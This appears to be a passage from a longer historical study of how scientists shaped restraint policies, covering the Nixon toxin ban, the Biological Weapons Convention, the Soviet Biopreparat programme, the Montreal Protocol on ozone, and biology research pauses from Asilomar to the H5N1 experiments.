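Meselson had more effect on the smaller question of toxins, which Nixon's announcement had left out. Toxins are poisons, such as botulinum, that bacteria and animals produce but that a chemist might also make. Officials had to decide whether they were biological weapons, which Nixon had just renounced, or chemical weapons, which he had kept. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin meant to incapacitate. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth further research, but they did not want to give up either one.

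According to Meselson, Kissinger gave Nixon a paper with three options: renounce all toxins, only those made by living organisms, or none. Kissinger recommended the second, although nobody on a battlefield could have told how a toxin had been made. Meselson guessed that Kissinger wanted to avoid a quarrel with Laird. In his own paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson argued for renouncing all of them. The paper was mostly technical, but in a section on the president's authority and credibility he quoted a newspaper editorial writer who asked how Nixon could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism".

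In February 1970 Nixon chose to renounce all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that only his paper's section on credibility had mattered to the president. This is Meselson's recollection at age 94, and members of Congress had also complained that toxins had been left out. But the State Department was the only main agency that wanted a complete ban, and Nixon chose it against his own adviser's recommendation, so Meselson's paper may well have been decisive. If so, Meselson, a biologist, changed the decision with a journalist's political argument. His scientific standing and his friendship with Kissinger got the argument read.

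In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order.

### A treaty without inspectors

Diplomats had negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together until Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. Nixon supported the idea. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, and the two powers then worked out the final text. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that they removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer these weapons. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council,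 where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto.

Washington lost little from the lack of inspections, since Nixon had already given up the weapons without asking for anything in return. Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is better than none because, as he learned from a Soviet diplomat, it allows someone from the foreign ministry to ask what will happen if the other side finds out when officials meet to consider a secret programme. However, very few people in Moscow were in a position to ask that question.

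### Ovchinnikov's case for a new programme

Soviet biology was weak in the 1960s. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Joseph Stalin and then Nikita Khrushchev to suppress genetics, and scientists who owed their careers to him still ran many laboratories after his fall in 1964. The weapons programme suffered as well. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in it, said it was so unproductive by the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it.

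Yuri Ovchinnikov gave the Soviet military a reason to keep its biological weapons program. He was a gifted chemist and a loyal party member. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, at 36, and soon afterwards one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) says he probably learned early about the work that led to genetic engineering, through his extensive contacts in the West. Contact between scientists of rival states had helped arms control at Pugwash, but in this case it seems to have alerted a Soviet scientist to a technology he could promote as a weapon.

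In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the Soviet Union needed to apply the new biology to weapons, and warned that the Americans were likely to use the same techniques to create deadlier germs. He modeled his letter on a physicist's 1938 memorandum urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. American researchers did not publish the key methods for combining DNA from different organisms until 1972 and 1973, so he was asking for a large, long-term commitment to a technology that barely existed.

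He may have cared more about biology than about weapons. He is said to have remarked that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure that he said it, but several former colleagues agreed that weapons were mainly a means of gaining political power and money for the scientists he favoured. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein reports a similar explanation from a talk by Leitenberg, that biologists saw the programme as a quick way to rebuild Soviet genetics. On this account they were closer to an interest group than to an epistemic community.

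Brezhnev left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defence, so Ovchinnikov also needed an ally there. He found one in General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the biological weapons programme since the 1950s and was defending it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Smirnov could strengthen Ovchinnikov's case for what genetic engineering might do by saying that the United States was already doing it. Despite Nixon's renunciation, he could claim that the Americans had merely moved the work to universities and private companies. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov would have seen a 1970 article in an American Army journal about "ethnic weapons", germs or poisons that would harm only certain peoples. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would normally have meant official approval.

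American intelligence officers made Smirnov's claim more believable. The FBI and the Army had been feeding false information to Moscow through a double agent, and after November 1969 they used him to report that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The White House learned of this in early 1971, and the deception stopped by mid-year. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

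Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the fullest history of the Soviet programme in 2012, but they had to reconstruct this decision from interviews because the Soviet documents on it are still secret. The scientists they interviewed had not been cleared to know about decisions at the top. The only source for Ovchinnikov's memorandum is Vladimir Pasechnik, who had heard about it from friends and later defected. Almost all the former weapons scientists named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate, but Zilinskas thinks the General Staff made the final choice. Without Ovchinnikov, the old programme would probably have continued on a small scale. Soviet officers copied most American military technology, so they might have turned to genetic engineering eventually, but they probably would not have spent so much on it so soon.

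Ovchinnikov's success is a reason not to treat access to leaders as a cause of restraint. He had more regular access to his country's leaders than Meselson ever had, and he used it to win backing for biological weapons. Both men were recognised experts who told their governments what a technology would do and why it mattered for national security. Some officers in both capitals doubted that biological weapons were worth the trouble. Scientists in Washington gave these officers more reasons to stop, while those in Moscow addressed the doubts by offering a new technology.

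Political centralization then made it difficult to contest Ovchinnikov's claims. Once officials knew that Brezhnev favoured a policy, they carried it out without question, and nobody outside a very small group could ask whether the American threat was real. Meselson's claims, by contrast, had to pass a review by several departments, and he could also take them to the Senate. But the United States had still run its own germ weapons programme for 26 years despite its open political system, partly because that programme was secret too.

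### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

A secret decree in 1971 created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. It reported to a new directorate of the General Staff under Smirnov. A second decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so Ovchinnikov's civilian colleagues also got their funding.

The programme grew mostly after Soviet diplomats signed the convention. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, run by Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, as well as a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar estimate of nearly 50 institutes and plants and five military sites. At least seven plants stood ready to produce thousands of tons of germs within a year if a major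 war seemed likely. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents for use in weapons. They also worked to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics and to alter the surfaces of germs so that vaccines and detectors would fail. Leitenberg found no sign that the finished weapons could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and he is not sure what the leadership wanted them for.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, whom American officials consulted, thought this explanation plausible for years. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team published maps showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Meselson's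 expertise and Soviet contacts had not kept him from finding the official lie plausible, because he could not check it until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. His account caused a sensation, but Leitenberg warned that only some of it was right and that Alibek was wrong to say the Soviets had put germs on intercontinental missiles.

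In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to end its biological weapons programme, and over the next year or so they raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his officials as many as 15 times. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Evgeny Velikhov had argued for openness when Gorbachev let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, but the senior academicians who dealt with biological weapons helped keep the programme going. Military officials also lied to Gorbachev about it, and by 1990 he was losing control of the country. To admit that the programme existed, he would have had to admit that the Soviet Union had been violating a treaty since 1975.

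Boris Yeltsin made that admission in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. He ordered an end to the offensive programme and promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their posts. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military biological laboratories. Russian negotiators dragged out discussion of the visits until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

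## Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol gives its members routine ways to gather evidence and tighten the rules. Governments adopted it in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, and it began by limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Restraint was easier than with nuclear weapons because no government thought that giving up these gases would expose it to attack, and the experts' main opponents were chemical companies and officials sympathetic to them. Still, governments agreed to halve their use of a product worth billions of dollars before scientists had established that it was causing the observed ozone loss.

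### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Companies adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they stay in the air long enough for winds to carry them into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine atoms.

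A free chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. This leaves an ordinary oxygen molecule and a molecule of chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms join and the chlorine is free again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom can repeat this cycle many thousands of times before it reacts with another gas to form a more stable compound. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so chlorine would keep building up in the stratosphere for decades even if factories held their output constant.

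Ozone loss is most severe over Antarctica. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere (NOAA 2026). Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks. Scientists worked out these reactions only after they had observed the ozone loss.

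### From spray cans to stalemate

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory that CFCs would destroy ozone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), recounts that researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier, estimating that each 1 per cent loss would cause 7,000 more cases a year. This link gave newspapers and legislators a simple reason to care about a danger that scientists had calculated but nobody had yet observed.

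A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory of ozone depletion was "purely speculative". American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Johnson Wax, a large producer of spray cans, stopped using CFCs and Oregon banned them in aerosols before the federal government acted, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency could act without waiting for proof. In 1978 the EPA used another law to ban CFC propellants except in essential products. American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent, at little cost, because other sprays and pumps did the same job.

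Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the European Community refused. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers, had great influence on the British government, and CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency. Europeans were also less worried than Americans. Most European governments settled for voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions.

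The scientific case then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was between 2 and 4 per cent. President Reagan's first appointees were sceptical of new regulation, and in 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Other uses of CFCs grew, and by 1984 world production had passed its level before the bans.

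In 1983, after William Ruckelshaus replaced Anne Gorsuch as head of the EPA, the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC aerosols too. This would have cost Americans almost nothing, since they already had a ban. Europeans preferred a cap on production capacity, which their companies could meet without cutting output. The talks stalled, and on 22 March 1985 governments settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but required no cuts.

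### The Antarctic finding

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground since 1957. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that by 1984 the springtime ozone layer above Antarctica had thinned by about 40 per cent. They suspected that CFCs were the cause. Other scientists thought changes in the winds or solar activity might be responsible. None of the models behind the earlier forecasts had predicted such a hole.

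The hole cannot explain the Vienna Convention, which diplomats had adopted two months before. It also did not give the negotiators in Montreal proof that CFCs were to blame. A Duke University timeline credits NASA's 1987 research flights into the hole with confirming the role of chlorine, but governments adopted the Protocol on 16 September, while scientists were still doing this work. *Protecting the ozone*, an article from the period, dates the scientists' conclusion about the cause to the following winter. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), from a collection by people closely involved in protecting the ozone layer, also says the proof was not conclusive when governments acted.

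The ozone hole could still make negotiators more anxious. It had grown to the size of the United States, and it showed that the atmosphere could change faster than the models allowed. Sunstein thinks the vivid image of a hole helped transform the negotiations. But the scientific basis for the cuts was an assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and others completed in 1986. It concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Scientists could reach that conclusion without knowing what had caused the hole.

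### Reagan's decision

When talks on a protocol began in December 1986, the American delegation, led by the diplomat Richard Benedick, sought cuts of up to 95 per cent. The State Department and the EPA supported him. Early in 1987 Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, and officials from the budget office and several other agencies tried to reopen the American position. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that one White House aide asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. The White House science office also had doubts, so the atmospheric scientists got their main support from the EPA, NASA and the State Department.

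In May, newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to a treaty. Critics called this the "Ray-Ban" plan, and a cartoon mocking it appeared across the country. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* suggests that the ridicule helped sway Reagan. The Senate, which had more formal power over any treaty, voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a prompt cut of at least 50 per cent and their virtual elimination.

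Hodel's side could not count on avoiding regulation if the talks failed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that put seismometers in Kazakhstan, had sued the EPA in 1984 to make it act under the 1977 law. State Department officials warned that without a treaty, the courts would force American companies, but not their foreign competitors, to make cuts. Congress had written the law when public concern was high, and a decade later it made delay risky for industry. Congress and the courts thus strengthened the officials who wanted a treaty, although dispersed power often helps a treaty's opponents.

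The President's Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first doubted the need for regulation, also came to support it. That spring it calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700. Hodel's allies could no longer present the treaty as the work of environmentalists who disregarded the economy.

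On 18 June Reagan met his divided advisers and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Benedick credited Secretary of State George Shultz, who had pressed for a decision and resisted any retreat. The National Security Archive also cites the economists' study and the weakness of conservatives in the administration during the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales. Reagan also had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987. Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that business backed the treaty and that substitutes would have a market. The documents do not show which of these factors mattered most to him.

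### The cuts agreed in Montreal

More than 60 countries met in Montreal that September, and about two dozen signed. The signatories agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and, according to the text in the British Foreign Office's 1990 treaty series, by 50 per cent from July 1998. They also agreed to freeze consumption of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the 95 per cent cut the United States wanted and the freeze the Europeans preferred.

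Under a draft by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the second cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of global consumption, voted otherwise after reviewing the evidence. The final text kept this arrangement but raised the consumption threshold. A government with doubts therefore had to find allies to stop the cut, whereas at Vienna it had only needed to withhold its consent.

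### DuPont's reversal and the London amendments

In 1986 DuPont had accepted an international freeze on CFCs as a precaution, but it denied that they posed an immediate danger and still resisted eliminating them. Early in March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists organised by NASA, reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

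DuPont also had commercial reasons for the change. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company expected to do well against foreign competitors in the market for new chemicals. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1988 the head of DuPont's Freon division described a large market for alternatives. But these reasons predated March, so the sudden change suggests that the panel's findings affected at least the timing. DuPont would have found it hard to defend CFCs in public or in court once an authoritative group had blamed them for the ozone hole.

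In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. They brought the 50 per cent cut forward to 1995 and added other chemicals to the treaty, including a widely used solvent. European governments now supported a clear timetable, and ICI, like DuPont, had become more interested in selling substitutes.

The London meeting also dealt with the absence of China and India from the protocol. Both governments argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. The 1987 text already let developing countries with low consumption increase their use for ten years before making cuts. But industrial countries could not protect the ozone layer if production moved elsewhere. American analysts estimated that by 2100 the world would lose 50 per cent of its ozone without controls, 49 per cent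 if only the United States acted, and about 1 per cent with a worldwide agreement.

The Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later to restrict trade with them in products containing CFCs, which threatened any non-member hoping to export refrigerators. In London, industrial countries also created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching away from CFCs. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and offered up to $80 million more if additional countries joined, mainly China and India. The trade measures had been in the treaty since 1987, but China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created. However, the first import bans began only in 1990, so the timing does not show whether the money alone would have been enough.

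### Why governments acted

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, attributes much of the timing and strictness of the controls to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials in several countries. They gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and in some cases controlled the channels through which decisions passed. Haas found members in the EPA, the State Department and UNEP as well as in laboratories. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina, Rowland, Farman and NASA's Robert Watson among the members, along with Benedick and his superior, John Negroponte.

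This inside advice was unusually effective because members of the community did some of the negotiating themselves. But Benedick and Negroponte were diplomats who learned about the atmosphere from other people. Haas counts officials whom the scientists had persuaded as members, so the community's power depends partly on where he draws its boundary. It would be more informative to ask why these officials accepted the argument when others with the same reports did not.

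The British government led the opposition to strict controls, even though Farman worked for a British institute and British ministers could read the same assessments as the Americans. The scientific findings alone therefore did not determine policy. The scientists had stronger allies inside the American government, as Haas would expect, but an aerosol ban would also have cost Britain more because American companies had already adapted to one. The comparison cannot separate the influence of well-placed experts from that of national interest.

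Karen Litfin's *Ozone discourses* (1994) emphasises the "knowledge brokers" who interpreted those findings and framed them for politicians. In the American cost-benefit studies, for example, EPA analysts counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and gave future lives considerable weight. An analyst who used the same atmospheric models but looked only 20 years ahead could have found much less reason to act. Litfin also argues that governments acted as a precaution before they had proof, and the dates of the Antarctic research support her. Governments agreed to the first cuts on the basis of a forecast, and agreed to eliminate CFCs after scientists had identified the cause of the ozone hole.

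Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to authoritative assessments. Until the mid-1980s, governments and companies could each cite the studies that suited them. Once scientists from many countries had reviewed the evidence together, an opponent had to explain why a national panel or a company's consultants knew better. In a passage Sunstein quotes, Parson says the most important factor behind the 50 per cent figure was a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months. He does not claim that the assessment determined the figure. He also stresses the role of industry engineers, who later found ways to do without CFCs and so made deeper cuts cheaper than governments had expected.

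Sunstein thinks that the United States acted mainly because it expected to gain. The EPA estimated that the Protocol would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them benefits of $3,575 billion, or $1,373 billion if no other country took part. These figures depended heavily on the value that analysts put on deaths far in the future. Daniel Magraw's response, published with the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. But the calculation did not have to be precise to influence officials, because the estimated benefits were so much larger than the costs.

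The economists could not have made this case without the scientists. Nobody can see CFCs destroying ozone, and before 1974 governments had no reason to link refrigerants to skin cancer. Without Molina and Rowland, other chemists might have found the danger later, perhaps after the Antarctic ozone hole appeared, but politicians would not have found it themselves. The US government listened to scientists more readily on ozone than on arms control because acting on ozone served American interests, whereas arms control experts had to persuade it to give up something it thought it needed.

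Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, objects that most accounts treat regulation as the cause of new technology and overlook the power companies had because they controlled that technology. This is a reasonable objection to histories that cover only scientists and diplomats. Governments would have found it much harder to ban refrigerants in 1990 if DuPont and ICI had insisted that no replacement could work. But companies had little reason to pay for new chemicals while the old ones remained cheap and legal. Litfin calls the problem "a chicken-and-egg situation", since substitutes depended on regulation and many people believed that regulation depended on substitutes. DuPont's interest therefore helps explain the quick elimination after 1988 more than it explains the Protocol itself, which DuPont wanted to limit to a freeze.

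### The assessment panels

The Protocol requires its members to reconsider the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its cost. The technology panel draws on industry engineers, who know whether a factory can clean circuit boards or make insulating foam without CFCs. Some of their employers stood to profit from the panel's findings, but companies now had an incentive to report that a substitute worked, as well as an incentive to defend the old product.

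The panels can only advise governments, but their reports have had unusually quick effects because the parties can tighten limits on a chemical already in the treaty without negotiating a new treaty. These "adjustments" bind every party, as the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains, whereas each government must ratify an amendment that adds a chemical. At Copenhagen in 1992 the parties brought the end of CFCs in industrial countries forward from 2000 to 1996, with a 75 per cent cut by 1994. A committee that can only warn a president has no comparable procedure. The panels are also harder to abolish than Nixon's science advisers were, because no single party to the Protocol can do it alone.

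The work is slow and deliberately repetitive. According to a NOAA timetable for the 2026 scientific assessment, authors revised two sets of drafts before outside scientists reviewed them, then met in Geneva in July to agree on the executive summary. Hundreds of scientists contributed, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) names chairs from Britain, the United States and Rwanda. A government that doubts the conclusions cannot easily dismiss them as foreign propaganda, because its own scientists took part in the process.

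Scientists can also check compliance by measuring banned chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country should have stopped producing, had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal production. Detecting the violation this way did not require inspectors at every factory, but finding the region responsible took years.

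### Recovery

The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the hole. The panel has since released the summary of its 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

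The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Scientists at NOAA and NASA attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and in November they still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman, a University of Maryland scientist who has long led NASA's ozone research team, said in NOAA's announcement that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

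The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that very little would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising emissions from these uses, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Ending the exemption would be harder than banning CFCs in spray cans, since companies use some of these substances to make plastics and the refrigerants that replaced CFCs.

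## Research pauses in biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that the group itself wanted to do, whereas the scientists who studied the ozone layer asked governments to restrict chemicals that other people made and sold. Biologists have called for several more pauses since then. Some governments turned these requests into rules, and in the United States the White House eventually took over most of the decision-making.

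### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes what followed. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975.

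Two years after Pollack's call, biologists had a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had found an enzyme that cut DNA so that the loose ends would stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Researchers who heard about this at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974.

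In July, Berg's group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early the next year.

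### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists, about 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list of participants. The 16 journalists present agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The biologists argued for three days. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Specialists in one kind of microbe suspected that specialists in another would write rules for them. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up regulating their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks the panel made the scientists more determined to agree on rules themselves. The organisers wrote a statement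 overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of safety measures, matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Minimal-risk work required laboratory coats, prompt disinfection and a ban on eating and smoking. High-risk work required air locks, showers for everyone leaving, and equipment to treat the air and waste. For the riskier experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria and viruses too weak to spread outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues wanted researchers to keep deferring a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They expected to begin with strict rules and adjust them as evidence came in.

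A new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. The full guidelines of June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice in the *Federal Register*. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding. The NIH relaxed them from January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm.

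Officials would almost certainly not have acted in 1975 without the biologists, because there had been no accident and hardly anyone outside the field knew what the new enzymes could do. This makes the Asilomar conference one of the clearest cases of expert influence. But the biologists were asking the government to endorse limits that they had written for themselves and expected to loosen.

### Why the pause held

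The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so most biologists gave up little. Few laboratories had the necessary skills. The NIH paid for much of the American work, and the Medical Research Council played a similar role in Britain. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to publish the result to get credit, and the readers would have included the colleagues who reviewed grant applications. The biotechnology industry barely existed and had no products to defend.

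Nobody at Asilomar argued that stopping research would help a military rival, although the Soviet Union was one. Five Soviet scientists attended, two of them from the institute directed by Yuri Ovchinnikov, who had already helped persuade Soviet leaders to pursue genetically engineered weapons. Their spokesman told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. If American officials had known about the Soviet programme, they might have been much less willing to let biologists decide when to stop and restart research.

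Critics have focused on who was missing from the meeting and what its organisers left off the agenda. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The organisers excluded biological weapons and ethics and concentrated on accidental leaks, the danger that molecular biologists felt best able to assess. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the attendees never formally discussed it. *CRISPR Democracy* links the narrow agenda to the later conflict over genetically modified crops, because the scientists had not considered the effects of releasing modified organisms on purpose.

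The criticism of the guest list is fair, since the people who stood to gain from the research wrote the rules for it. But a broader agenda may not have worked. The participants had enough trouble agreeing on what kind of laboratory each experiment needed, and were very unlikely to settle the future of farming in the same week. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, but it also left many people with good reason to reopen the question.

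### Cambridge and Congress

The first serious challenge came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at the second-highest level of containment. Some of its biologists thought this unsafe and invited a city councillor to hear the argument. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, learned of the plan from a newspaper and opened hearings in June 1976, on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines.

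The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. The board met twice a week that autumn and questioned scientists on both sides. In February 1977 the city adopted the board's recommendations in an ordinance that banned the most dangerous class of experiments, made the NIH guidelines compulsory and created a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees.

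Time's *Doomsday* described the standards as only slightly stricter than the federal ones, but some of the scientists disagreed. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, cites a letter from David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complaining that Cambridge forbade work that the NIH allowed. But the rules did not drive biotechnology away. In 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge over neighbouring towns, partly because the city had already been through a public dispute that the other towns might still face. By 2024 about 90 communities around Boston had rules of their own, and Scheffler argues that companies came to value them because they reduced the business risk of public opposition.

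Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported. A milder House bill would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to private laboratories for two years, as Zimmerman explained for a subcommittee in *The Recombinant DNA Act*.

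None of the bills became law. Congress was divided, and scientists lobbied hard. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because the NIH could revise them quickly. According to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules, and withdrew its support from one bill after an amendment weakened that provision. Meanwhile, the danger was beginning to look smaller, as a 1977 conference concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. The biologists who had asked for restrictions in 1974 thus helped to keep them out of federal law. Because power was dispersed, a mayor could reopen the scientists' decision in one city while a divided Congress left it in place elsewhere.

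### From the influenza pause to the White House

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Supporters thought the experiments would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus could leak from a laboratory, or that a terrorist could make it by following the published method. Research that gives a microbe new or stronger abilities became known as gain-of-function research.

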